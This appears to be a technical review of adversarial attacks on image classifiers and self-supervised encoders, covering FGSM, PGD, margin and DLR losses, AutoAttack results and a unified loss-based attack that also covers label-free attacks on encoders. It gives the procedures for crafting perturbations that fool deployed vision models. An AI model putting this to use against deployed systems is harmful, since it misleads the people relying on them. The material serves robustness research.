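# Supervised and unsupervised adversarial attacks as one loss-based attack

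## Adversarial examples, labels and encoders

An adversarial attack deliberately makes a small change to a neural network's input so that the network makes a mistake. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could make an image classifier give almost any answer by changing a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice. In one demonstration, they took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled correctly, and adjusted the pixels until it labelled them all as ostriches.

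Standard attacks on classifiers use a label, which is either the input's true class or the class that the attacker wants the classifier to output. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) showed that the best known of these attacks are all ways of maximising a classification loss over a small neighbourhood of the input. But many networks now in use output no class, so an attacker has no label to use. In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) replaced the classification loss with an arbitrary differentiable loss, so that attacks with labels (supervised) and without them (unsupervised) take the same form.

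### Norm balls and gradients

A network takes in an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, and researchers usually scale every value to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker takes a clean image x and adds a perturbation δ, a list of the same length, to get x̂ = x + δ. The perturbation has to be small, since otherwise the attacker could swap in a different picture. Researchers usually enforce this by requiring x̂ to lie in a norm ball B(x, ε), the set of all inputs within distance ε of x.

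Which images the ball contains depends on the distance used. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding pixel values, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.05 lets the attacker change every value in the image by up to 0.05. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. An ℓ2 ball limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a few pixels. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5 under both measures, but changing all 150,528 values by 0.05 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 and an ℓ2 distance of about 19.4.

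Neither distance measures how similar two images look to people. Mądry and colleagues used the ℓ∞ ball to approximate visual similarity and left fuller notions of it to future work. Petrov and Kwiatkowska assume that ε is small enough for x̂ to keep the meaning of x. In their experiments ε is 0.05 or 0.10, about 13 or 26 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary 8-bit image. In their sample pictures at the larger radius, the perturbations that fool ordinary encoders are visible as noise. An attack can be visible and still satisfy the assumption, which only requires that the meaning stay the same.

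Random noise is a poor way to find a harmful point in the ball. When Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, the digits were hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

The attacker does better by using a gradient. A loss L is a number that grows as a model's output gets worse by some standard. For a classifier, it typically grows as the probability of the correct class falls. Training differentiates the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjusts them to lower it. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the input x. The gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. To raise the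 loss, the attacker increases the values with positive entries and decreases those with negative entries.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose the model's score is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the most effective perturbation shifts each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. This raises the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of values and m is the average size of a weight. The ℓ∞ distance stays at ε however large the image is, but the effect on the score grows with n. With ε = 0.007, m = 0.01 and n = 150,528, the score rises by about 10.5. Random noise mostly cancels out because its product with any fixed w is zero on average. Deep networks are not linear, but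 Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same explanation to apply. With ε = 0.007, they changed how GoogLeNet, a deep image classifier, classified a photograph.

An attacker can compute the exact gradient only with white-box access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines this in its taxonomy of attacks as full knowledge of a system, including its training data. Petrov and Kwiatkowska require only that the attacker can compute the model's output f(x) and its derivative with respect to x for any input x. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do both.

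### Classifiers and encoders

A classifier maps an input to a score for each class on a fixed list, while an encoder maps it to a vector, called its representation, whose entries don't correspond to named classes. ResNet-50, a standard image network, outputs 2,048 numbers per image when its final classification layer is removed. These numbers mean little individually, but together they are useful because a good encoder places images with similar content near one another, so a fairly simple second model can use them for tasks such as classification.

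The second model performs a downstream task, such as classifying images, estimating how far away things are, or writing captions. If g is the second model, the whole system computes g(f(x)), and g's only information about the image is f(x). For classification, the simplest g is a linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a frozen encoder's representations of labelled images. Its accuracy on new images serves as a measure of how good the representations are. In this setup, the probe may be the only part trained with class labels.

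Self-supervised training is what makes it possible to leave them out earlier. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each training step takes a batch of N unlabelled images and makes two views of each one by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. The encoder, followed by a small extra network, turns the 2N views into vectors z. For two views i and j of the same image, the contrastive loss is

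ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is cosine similarity, τ is a constant, and the sum runs over every view k in the batch except i itself. The loss is low when the two views of one image have similar vectors and the views of other images have dissimilar ones. Knowing which two views came from the same picture thus does the work that a class label does in ordinary training, and the computer gets that knowledge for free. Chen and colleagues then discard the extra network and keep the encoder. A linear probe on it reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, which matched a ResNet-50 that had learned from the labels directly.

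Contrastive training is only one way of doing this. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods, some of which hide parts of an image and train the network to fill them in, while others group images into clusters. The paper introduces Meta's DINOv3 encoder, which has 7 billion parameters and learned from 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Few organisations could afford to repeat that training, and few need to, because Meta released the weights under a commercial licence and a single frozen copy serves many tasks. According to Meta's release announcement, also titled *DINOv3* (2025), the World Resources Institute uses the encoder to detect tree loss in satellite images, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses its predecessor, DINOv2, in exploration robots for Mars. Encoders are also used as parts of larger models. PaliGemma, one of the test cases in *Dithering Defense*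 (2026), joins a language model to a frozen image encoder called SigLIP.

### Attacking a model that outputs no class

The usual definition of an adversarial example does not fit an encoder, because an encoder does not classify its input. NIST defines adversarial examples as samples whose classification an attacker can change. Mądry and colleagues maximise a loss, L(θ, x, y), that depends on the model's parameters θ, the input x and a label y, but an encoder does not use y.

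One way to attack an encoder trained without labels is to put a classifier on top and attack the two together. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013 with QuocNet, a network trained without labels on about 10 million images from YouTube. They trained a classifier on its features to tell cars from everything else, then found small perturbations that made it miss the cars. The experiment shows that a system built on unlabelled training can be fragile, but it tested only car detection. Measuring the fragility of the encoder itself this way would mean repeating the attack for every task, and an attacker who did not know the task could not use this method.

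Petrov and Kwiatkowska describe an attack that avoids the difficulty. They call it impersonation. A developer builds a private classifier on a public encoder. The attacker has downloaded the encoder, so has white-box access to f, but has no access to the classifier g. The aim is to make a photograph of a cat pass for a dog. The attacker picks a photograph t of a dog, computes its representation f(t), and searches the norm ball around the cat photograph x for the input whose representation comes closest:

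find x̂ in B(x, ε) that minimises d(f(x̂), f(t)).

Here d is a divergence, a non-negative measure of the difference between two representations that is zero only when they are equal. Straight-line distance is one example. As in an attack on a classifier, the search uses the gradient with respect to the input, but here it changes the input to reduce d. The attacker chose t with the label "dog" in mind, but the computation does not use that label.

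This attack is likely, but not guaranteed, to fool a classifier that the attacker has never seen. If the search succeeded perfectly, so that f(x̂) = f(t), then g(f(x̂)) = g(f(t)) for every g, and any downstream model would give the altered cat the same output as the real dog. Usually the two representations only come close, so a boundary between classes may still run between them, depending on g.

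Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested how often the attack works on photographs from a collection of 25,000 cats and dogs, using only those that a linear probe classified correctly. They paired cats with dogs, attacked each picture with its partner as the target, and ran the probe on the results. The probe was not used to construct the attack. On MOCOv2, a self-supervised encoder trained with a contrastive loss, the probe misclassified about three quarters of the attacked pictures after 50 steps.

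In NIST's terms, an attack on the combined system is gray-box, since the attacker knows one part completely and the other not at all. The threat model also assumes that the developer hasn't changed the encoder. Fine-tuning it changes f, so the attacker's copy no longer matches exactly. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) assumes a stronger attacker, whose examples keep working after fine-tuning.

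Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, start from a similar position and call the attacker's chosen picture a "threat image". They train a second network to produce a perturbation for any picture, instead of searching afresh for each one. The perturbation pulls the picture's representation towards that of the threat image. They present this as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but impersonation already had a chosen target in 2022, and the trained generator is the newer part. They tested ten encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images. The attack needs no knowledge of the downstream task, but it worked much better on some tasks than on others. When the attacker's pictures and the task both came from CIFAR-10, nearly every altered picture received the class of the threat image. When the attacker kept CIFAR-10 but the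 task used a separate collection of animal photographs, the average success rate fell to 61%, with individual encoders between 21% and 98%.

An attacker may also have no target and only want to move the representation far from where it was. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) presents an attack that makes no reference to any task, yet it disrupted image classification, captioning, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. Success is harder to define for an encoder than for a classifier, where one can check whether the class changed. An encoder provides only a distance, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska point out that the same distance can matter more in some regions of the representation space than in others, because some are more crowded.

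### Notation

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | the clean input, a list of n values between 0 and 1 |
| x̂ | the perturbed input, x + δ |
| ε | the radius of the norm ball B(x, ε); with the ℓ∞ norm, the most that any value may change |
| α | the step size, how far an attack moves each value in one step |
| f | the model under attack: a classifier in a supervised attack, an encoder in an unsupervised one |
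| d | a divergence between two representations |
| L | the loss that the attack maximises |

Attacks that take many steps normally use a step size α much smaller than ε. Petrov and Kwiatkowska mostly use α = 0.001, so with ε = 0.05 a pixel value needs fifty steps in the same direction to get from the centre of the ball to its edge.

An attacker with a label y raises the classification loss of f(x̂) against y. An attacker with only an encoder lowers d(f(x̂), f(t)) to imitate a target t, or raises d(f(x̂), f(x)) to move away from the clean image x. All three attacks search the same ball using the same kind of gradient. Can a single formula cover both the label-based and encoder-based attacks, with only the loss L left to choose?

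## How FGSM and PGD maximise a classification loss inside a norm ball

For attacks that use a label, Mądry and colleagues found such a formula by changing the problem that training solves. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss L(θ, x, y) low on average over pairs of an input x and its label y. Mądry and colleagues let an adversary alter each input first, by adding any perturbation δ from an allowed set S. Training then has to solve

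minimise over θ: ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over input-label pairs. For images, S usually contains every δ that keeps x + δ inside the ℓ∞ ball B(x, ε). Mathematicians call this a saddle-point or min-max problem, because it asks for the lowest value that a maximum can have.

In the inner maximisation, an attacker keeps θ fixed and searches the ball around one input for the perturbation with the highest loss. Adversarial training is the outer minimisation, which adjusts θ to reduce that highest loss.

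Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, equals −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. If L is cross-entropy, a maximum below log 2 (about 0.69) over the ball guarantees that no allowed perturbation can change the class, because p_y stays above one half throughout the ball. An attack cannot establish that the maximum is this low, because it may not find it. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* that a search that misses the maximum gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier gets right under every allowed perturbation.

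Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form to the statistician Abraham Wald, who wrote in 1945 about decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Huang and colleagues and Shaham and colleagues had already applied a version of it to adversarial training, but both groups replaced the loss with a linear approximation, so their attacks took a single step. Shaham and colleagues tested only against FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an attacker allowed changes that large can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that a classifier cannot tell them apart, but the one-step attack failed to find this grey image.

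### FGSM from a linear approximation

Let g = ∇ₓL(θ, x, y) be the gradient of the loss at the clean input. For a small perturbation,

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ.

The first term is fixed, so the attacker needs the δ that maximises g·δ, the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other entries are. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The best perturbation is therefore ε·sign(g), and the predicted gain in loss is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. This is FGSM:

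x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For a linear model, g is a constant multiple of the weight vector w, and the gain is the ε·m·n that Goodfellow and colleagues calculated.

An ℓ2 limit bounds the entries of δ jointly. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives g·δ ≤ ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε‖g‖₂, with equality when δ = εg/‖g‖₂. This is therefore the best perturbation, and its gain is ε‖g‖₂. For g = (3, −4, 0) and ε = 0.1, the ℓ∞ step is (0.1, −0.1, 0), with a gain of 0.7, and the ℓ2 step is (0.06, −0.08, 0), with a gain of 0.5. The ℓ2 step changes the second entry most because that entry affects the loss most.

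Both steps are optimal for the linear approximation, which gets worse as ε grows. Mądry and colleagues compared FGSM with PGD on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8 brightness steps out of 255. A wide residual network with ordinary training classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly. FGSM reduced this to 32.7%, and 20 steps of PGD reduced it to 3.5%. When they trained the same architecture on FGSM examples, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. The network had learned to handle the points that FGSM produces but was still vulnerable to others in the ball.

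Whether robust accuracy collapses depends on the radius. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained with FGSM on CIFAR-10 kept 74.72% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 and 61.58% at 4/255, but 0.00% at 10/255. Training against a one-step attack is reasonable only while the loss is close to linear across the ball.

### PGD, line by line

PGD recomputes the gradient as it moves. For an ℓ∞ ball, it runs as follows:

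1. Choose a random start x⁰ = x + u, with each entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε.
2. At the current point xᵏ, compute the gradient gᵏ of L(θ, xᵏ, y) with respect to the input.
3. Take a signed step to z = xᵏ + α·sign(gᵏ).
4. Project z back into the ball by moving each zᵢ to the nearest value between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε.
5. Clip each value to the range from 0 to 1, so that the result is a valid image, and call it xᵏ⁺¹.
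6. Return to line 2 until the chosen number of steps is complete.

Suppose ε = 0.05 and α = 0.02. If a pixel started at 0.40 and is now at 0.44, an upward step takes it to 0.46, and the projection brings it back to 0.45. If a pixel started at 0.98 and is now at 0.99, the same step takes it to 1.01, which is inside the ball but not a valid brightness, so clipping lowers it to 1. In an ℓ2 ball, the step follows g/‖g‖₂ instead of the sign of g, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

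FGSM is PGD with one step, α = ε and no random start. BIM takes many steps but starts at x. Different starts can lead to different maxima, so an attacker can run PGD from several random starts on one image and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues used one start per image in training, because each image gets a new start the next time it is used. Their CIFAR-10 training attack took seven steps of 2/255, enough to move a pixel value by 14/255, nearly the full width of the ball.

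A targeted attack needs two changes. The attacker puts the chosen class t in place of the true label y and goes down the gradient instead of up:

z = xᵏ − α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, t)).

A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen class t, so it maximises −L(θ, x̂, t) over the same norm ball as an untargeted attack. *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) scores untargeted attacks by the classifier's remaining accuracy, and targeted attacks by the share of images classified as the chosen class.

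### How close PGD comes to the maximum

A deep network's loss is not a concave function of the input, so it can have many local maxima, and an attack that follows gradients may stop at a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images from MNIST (the standard set of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For any one image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinarily and adversarially trained networks.

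The points where the runs ended were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped in the middle of the line joining two of these points but stayed well above its value at a random point. So the ball contains many separate maxima of about the same height, and an attacker loses little by stopping at any of them.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients will find much better maxima than PGD. They acknowledged that a much higher, isolated maximum could still exist. Their histograms cover only cross-entropy, so they cannot show whether a different loss would have led to more misclassified images.

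### Why training on the worst example works

Adversarial training runs PGD on the current network and then updates θ with the gradient of the loss at the perturbed inputs, as though they were ordinary training data. It is not obvious that this lowers ρ(θ), because the worst perturbation δ* depends on θ and the update ignores how δ* changes with θ.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, gives conditions under which the update may ignore it. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S. The theorem requires S to be compact, as a norm ball is, and L to be differentiable in θ, with a gradient that varies continuously with both θ and δ. If only one δ* attains the maximum, then

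∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where the right-hand side treats δ* as a constant. Roughly, δ* is already the best choice, so a slight shift in it has no first-order effect on the loss.

Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Common components such as ReLU units and max-pooling make the loss non-differentiable at some points, and PGD finds local maxima where the theorem needs global ones. Mądry and colleagues answer that the non-differentiable points form a set of measure zero, which training will never hit in practice. They also note that a local maximum is the global maximum over some smaller set S′, so the update still makes progress against an adversary confined to S′. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) makes the more cautious claim that the theorem does not strictly apply when the inner solution is inexact, and that the case for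 adversarial training rests on its good results in practice.

When several perturbations share the maximum loss, a step against the gradient at one of them can fail to lower φ, contrary to a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. Suppose two perturbations give equal loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) with respect to two weights. A small step of size η against the first gradient changes the weights by (−2η, −η). The first loss falls by 5η, but the second rises by η, so the maximum rises. A small step along (0, −1) would have lowered both. For losses that are convex in θ, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gives the general form of the theorem, which replaces the single gradient with the gradients at all the maximisers and their weighted averages.

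Exact ties must be rare, but the restart experiment found many separate perturbations with nearly equal losses, where a training step of ordinary size could have the same problem. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes a remedy from 2023, Danskin's Descent Direction, which computes the gradients at several adversarial examples and looks for the combination that gives the steepest descent. Mądry and colleagues used the single-example update, and their loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

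Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept 89.3% accuracy at ε = 0.3 under the strongest attack they tried, 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. They believed these were the first networks to resist such a broad set of attacks this well.

### Cross-entropy and misclassification

An attacker wants to maximise a classifier's 0-1 loss, which is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right. That loss is flat except at the boundaries between classes, so its gradient gives no direction to follow. The attacker therefore uses cross-entropy as a surrogate, because it is differentiable and usually rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake.

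Maximising cross-entropy usually leads to a misclassification, but it can miss one that is within reach. Suppose that the first of three classes is correct, and that the attacker can reach two points in the ball. The classifier gives the classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 at one point, and 0.45, 0.55 and 0 at the other. The cross-entropy is 0.92 at the first point and 0.80 at the second, so an attack that maximises it perfectly picks the first, where the classifier is right, even though the classifier is wrong at the second.

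The margin loss avoids this error. It is the highest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit, where the logits z are the scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. The loss is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. In the example, it is −0.29 at the first point and 0.20 at the second. Attack papers often call it the CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner.

Cross-entropy has a second weakness, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, explain with its gradient:

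∇ₓL = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, summed over the classes i ≠ y.

If the classifier gives the correct class a probability p_y close to 1, every other pᵢ is close to 0 and the whole gradient is nearly zero. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so a tiny gradient would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers round very small numbers to zero, and the sign of zero is zero, so PGD stops changing the input. Researchers call this gradient masking, meaning that adversarial examples exist but following the gradient does not find them.

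A network's gradients can be masked without making it any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000, for example, changes no predicted class but pushes the highest probability to almost exactly 1. Croce and Hein found masked gradients in a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, which classified 81.30% of clean images correctly. An attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced its accuracy only to 79.67%, which made the defence look almost perfectly robust, but almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, PGD on the same loss began to work.

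They also proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. It divides the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, so multiplying every logit by the same constant leaves the ratio unchanged. A targeted version of DLR reduced the Atzmon model's accuracy to 41.16%. On a defence by Pang and colleagues, accuracy was 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack and 0% under targeted DLR.

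To compare losses more widely, Croce and Hein ran the same attack, Auto-PGD, on 43 models trained for ℓ∞ robustness. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of 2ε. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found so far.

| Loss | Formula | Changes if all logits are multiplied by a constant? | Average robust accuracy over 43 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) | yes | 54.00% |
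| Margin (CW) | −z_y + max zᵢ over i ≠ y | yes | 49.46% |
| DLR | margin ÷ (largest z − third-largest z) | no | 48.53% |

Lower figures mean a stronger attack. The margin and DLR losses were close on average, but on individual models the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

### Robust accuracy since 2018

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, which counts a model as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the targeted DLR loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. For all but one of 49 published models, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13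 the drop was more than 10 points. The networks of Mądry and colleagues held up far better than most, with robust accuracy of 88.50% on MNIST and 44.04% on CIFAR-10, within two points of the original figures.

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. In April 2026, its best CIFAR-10 model at ε = 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, and the network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading model on 300 million synthetic images in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks their model first.

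*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with a score of 75.28% under standard AutoAttack. MeanSparse adds an extra operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. RobustBench also lists a score of 73.10% under a stronger attack, which replaces the added operation with a smoother one when computing gradients, and under that attack the addition no longer helps.

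Bunzel's average robust accuracy over 98 CIFAR-10 models is 53.44%. The models' clean accuracy averages 87.49%, 12 points below that of the best ordinary classifier.

Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that more computing power will close the gap. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, partly because of the norm ball itself. They showed people the images that had fooled their best network and estimated that about 10% of AutoAttack's images no longer fitted their original labels. The assumption that every point in the ball keeps the meaning of x fails for those images, and a classifier that gives the "wrong" answer may be giving the label a person would give.

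### Attacking with several losses

An attacker can also change the loss between restarts. Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted attack picks one wrong class t for each restart and maximises z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus that of the correct class y.

They explain the advantage of MultiTargeted with a linear classifier with three classes and a single input value. Class 2 overtakes the correct class at the left end of the allowed interval, while class 1 gets closer to the correct class towards the right end but never overtakes it. The margin loss rises towards both ends. A run that starts on the right climbs to the right end and fails, so two random restarts succeed only 75% of the time. MultiTargeted targets class 1 and fails, then targets class 2 and succeeds wherever it starts.

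For a linear model, the margin loss is the maximum of several linear functions z_t − z_y, so it is convex, and gradient ascent can reach different local maxima depending on where it starts. Maximising a single z_t − z_y over a convex set avoids this problem because any local maximum of a linear function there is also global. Gowal and colleagues proved that for a linear model with C classes and a convex set of allowed inputs, C − 1 restarts of MultiTargeted always find an optimal attack.

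Deep networks with adversarial training are often close to linear near a data point, and there MultiTargeted mostly keeps its advantage over PGD. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, well-tuned PGD with 180 restarts left 44.51% accuracy, and MultiTargeted with the same number of gradient computations left 44.05%. On their MNIST network PGD was stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network is far from linear around its data, so many restarts with one loss helped more than changing the loss. Both gaps are under half a point, so the original PGD evaluation had missed little on these two networks.

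Other attacks use several losses in one run. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found that no single loss was reliable on every model, and that switching from cross-entropy to margin or DLR partway through lowered robust accuracy by about another percentage point on average. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) optimises eight losses together. Four are cross-entropy, margin, DLR and boosted cross-entropy, and automated searches over possible formulas produced the other four. The attack keeps a small set of perturbed images and optimises them to make each loss high on at least one image.

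On 17 models from RobustBench, the eight-loss attack, using five perturbed images, fooled the classifier on 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more test images than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy with five restarts. The losses rarely conflicted, as 61.3% of the adversarial examples that mattered on CIFAR-10 scored well on all eight. AutoAttack was still slightly stronger on one wide residual network. The eight-loss attack succeeded on 32.49% of images, leaving 67.51% correctly classified, while RobustBench lists 67.31% for the same model under AutoAttack.

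Guo and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with each loss separately. On all 17 models, the most successful loss was one of the four from the automated searches. Two of those four, as printed, contain no label. One of these two rises as the classifier's confidence in its top class falls, whatever that class is. If the classifier is right at the start, its top class is the true one, so the attack pushes away from the correct answer without using the label. One or the other of these two losses was the most successful of the eight on 8 of the 17 models. Guo and colleagues still needed labels to count successes, but an attacker with the classifier and no labels could compute the same perturbations.

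## The general loss-based attack and what it covers

Guo and colleagues ran their two label-free losses inside the same attack as cross-entropy, with the same ball and kind of step. Petrov and Kwiatkowska generalize this substitution by defining loss-based attacks, in which the attacker follows the FGSM or PGD procedure with any differentiable loss.

### L-FGSM, L-PGD and L-BIM

The one-step version, L-FGSM, has a loss L(f, x) with two arguments, the network f and the clean input x. The attacker computes

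x̂ = clip(x + α·sign(∇ₓL(f, x))),

where clip moves every value back into the range from 0 to 1. The formula has no projection, so α must be at most ε to guarantee that x̂ stays in B(x, ε).

The many-step version, L-PGD, has a loss L(f, x, x̂ₖ), whose third argument is the perturbed input after k steps. The attacker starts at a random point and repeats one update:

x̂₀ = clip(x + r), with each entry of r drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

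x̂ₖ₊₁ = clip(Π[x̂ₖ + α·sign(∇L(f, x, x̂ₖ))])

Here Π is projection onto the ℓ∞ ball B(x, ε), and the gradient is with respect to x̂ₖ only. L-BIM is the same attack without the random start, so x̂₀ = x.

The attacker changes x̂ₖ and keeps x fixed as a reference. The loss takes the whole network f as an argument, although a classification loss needs only the network's output at x̂ₖ. An attacker without a label needs something else to compare f(x̂ₖ) with, and passing f lets the loss use the network's output at x, at a different image or at an altered copy of x.

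Petrov and Kwiatkowska write the losses with a few helper functions:

- π(x) is the true class of x, and π̄(x) is any other class.
- σ(x) is another sample from the data, different from x.
- κ(x) is another view of x, such as a cropped or recoloured copy.

In L-PGD, the helper functions take the clean x, so their values stay fixed while the attacker moves x̂ₖ.

### Known attacks by substitution

A classifier fits this notation if f(x) is its vector of class scores. Let L_cl be a classification loss such as cross-entropy. With

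L(f, x, x̂) = L_cl(f(x̂), π(x)),

L-PGD becomes untargeted PGD. With the loss −L_cl(f(x̂), π̄(x)), it becomes targeted PGD. L-FGSM gives the untargeted and targeted one-step attacks in the same way, with x in place of x̂.

The attacks on encoders use a representation in place of the class and a divergence d in place of L_cl. For example, the impersonation attack maximises −d(f(x̂), f(σ(x))), where σ(x) is the dog photograph the attacker picked as a target.

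Petrov and Kwiatkowska also rewrite attacks from seven earlier papers, most of which used them to train robust encoders. Alayrac et al. (2019) and Nguyen et al. (2022) used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Cemgil et al. (2020) used the Wasserstein distance on variational autoencoders, whose encoders output a normal distribution for each input. Kim et al. (2020), Jiang et al. (2020), Ho and Vasconcelos (2020) and Fan et al. (2021) used contrastive losses. Some of these attacks perturb a whole batch X of N inputs together, which requires a joint loss L̄(f, X).

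| Attack | Loss to maximise | What the loss depends on besides f and the perturbed input | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, untargeted | L_cl(f(x), π(x)) | true label | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| FGSM, targeted | −L_cl(f(x), π̄(x)) | chosen label | variant of FGSM |
| PGD, untargeted | L_cl(f(x̂), π(x)) | true label | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, targeted | −L_cl(f(x̂), π̄(x)) | chosen label | variant of PGD |
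| U-FGSM, untargeted | d(f(x), f(x + η)), with η a tiny shift | nothing but η | Petrov and Kwiatkowska |
| U-FGSM, targeted | −d(f(x), f(σ(x))) | another sample | Petrov and Kwiatkowska |
| U-PGD, untargeted | d(f(x̂), f(x)) | clean input | Petrov and Kwiatkowska |
| U-PGD, targeted | −d(f(x̂), f(σ(x))) | another sample | Petrov and Kwiatkowska |
| U-PGD with KL divergence | KL divergence between outputs for x and x̂ | clean input | Alayrac and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues |
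| U-PGD with Wasserstein distance | Wasserstein distance between output distributions for x and x̂ | clean input | Cemgil and colleagues |
| Instance-wise contrastive | contrastive loss of x̂ | another view, another sample | Kim and colleagues |
| Adversarial-to-Standard | contrastive loss of x̂ | another view, other samples | Jiang and colleagues |
| Adversarial-to-Adversarial, Dual Stream | joint contrastive loss of two perturbed views | another view, batch | Jiang and colleagues |
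| Batch contrastive, one step | joint contrastive loss | another view, batch | Ho and Vasconcelos |
| AdvCL | joint contrastive loss over several views | two views, high-frequency part of x, batch | Fan and colleagues |

Petrov and Kwiatkowska arrange the attacks in a hierarchy with one branch for one-step attacks and another for multi-step attacks. The batch-wise form is at the top of each branch. L-FGSM and L-PGD are below it, because an attack on one input is an attack on a batch of size one. Supervised PGD, U-PGD and the contrastive attacks on single inputs are below L-PGD. The attacks with KL and Wasserstein divergences are special cases of untargeted U-PGD, so they are one level lower.

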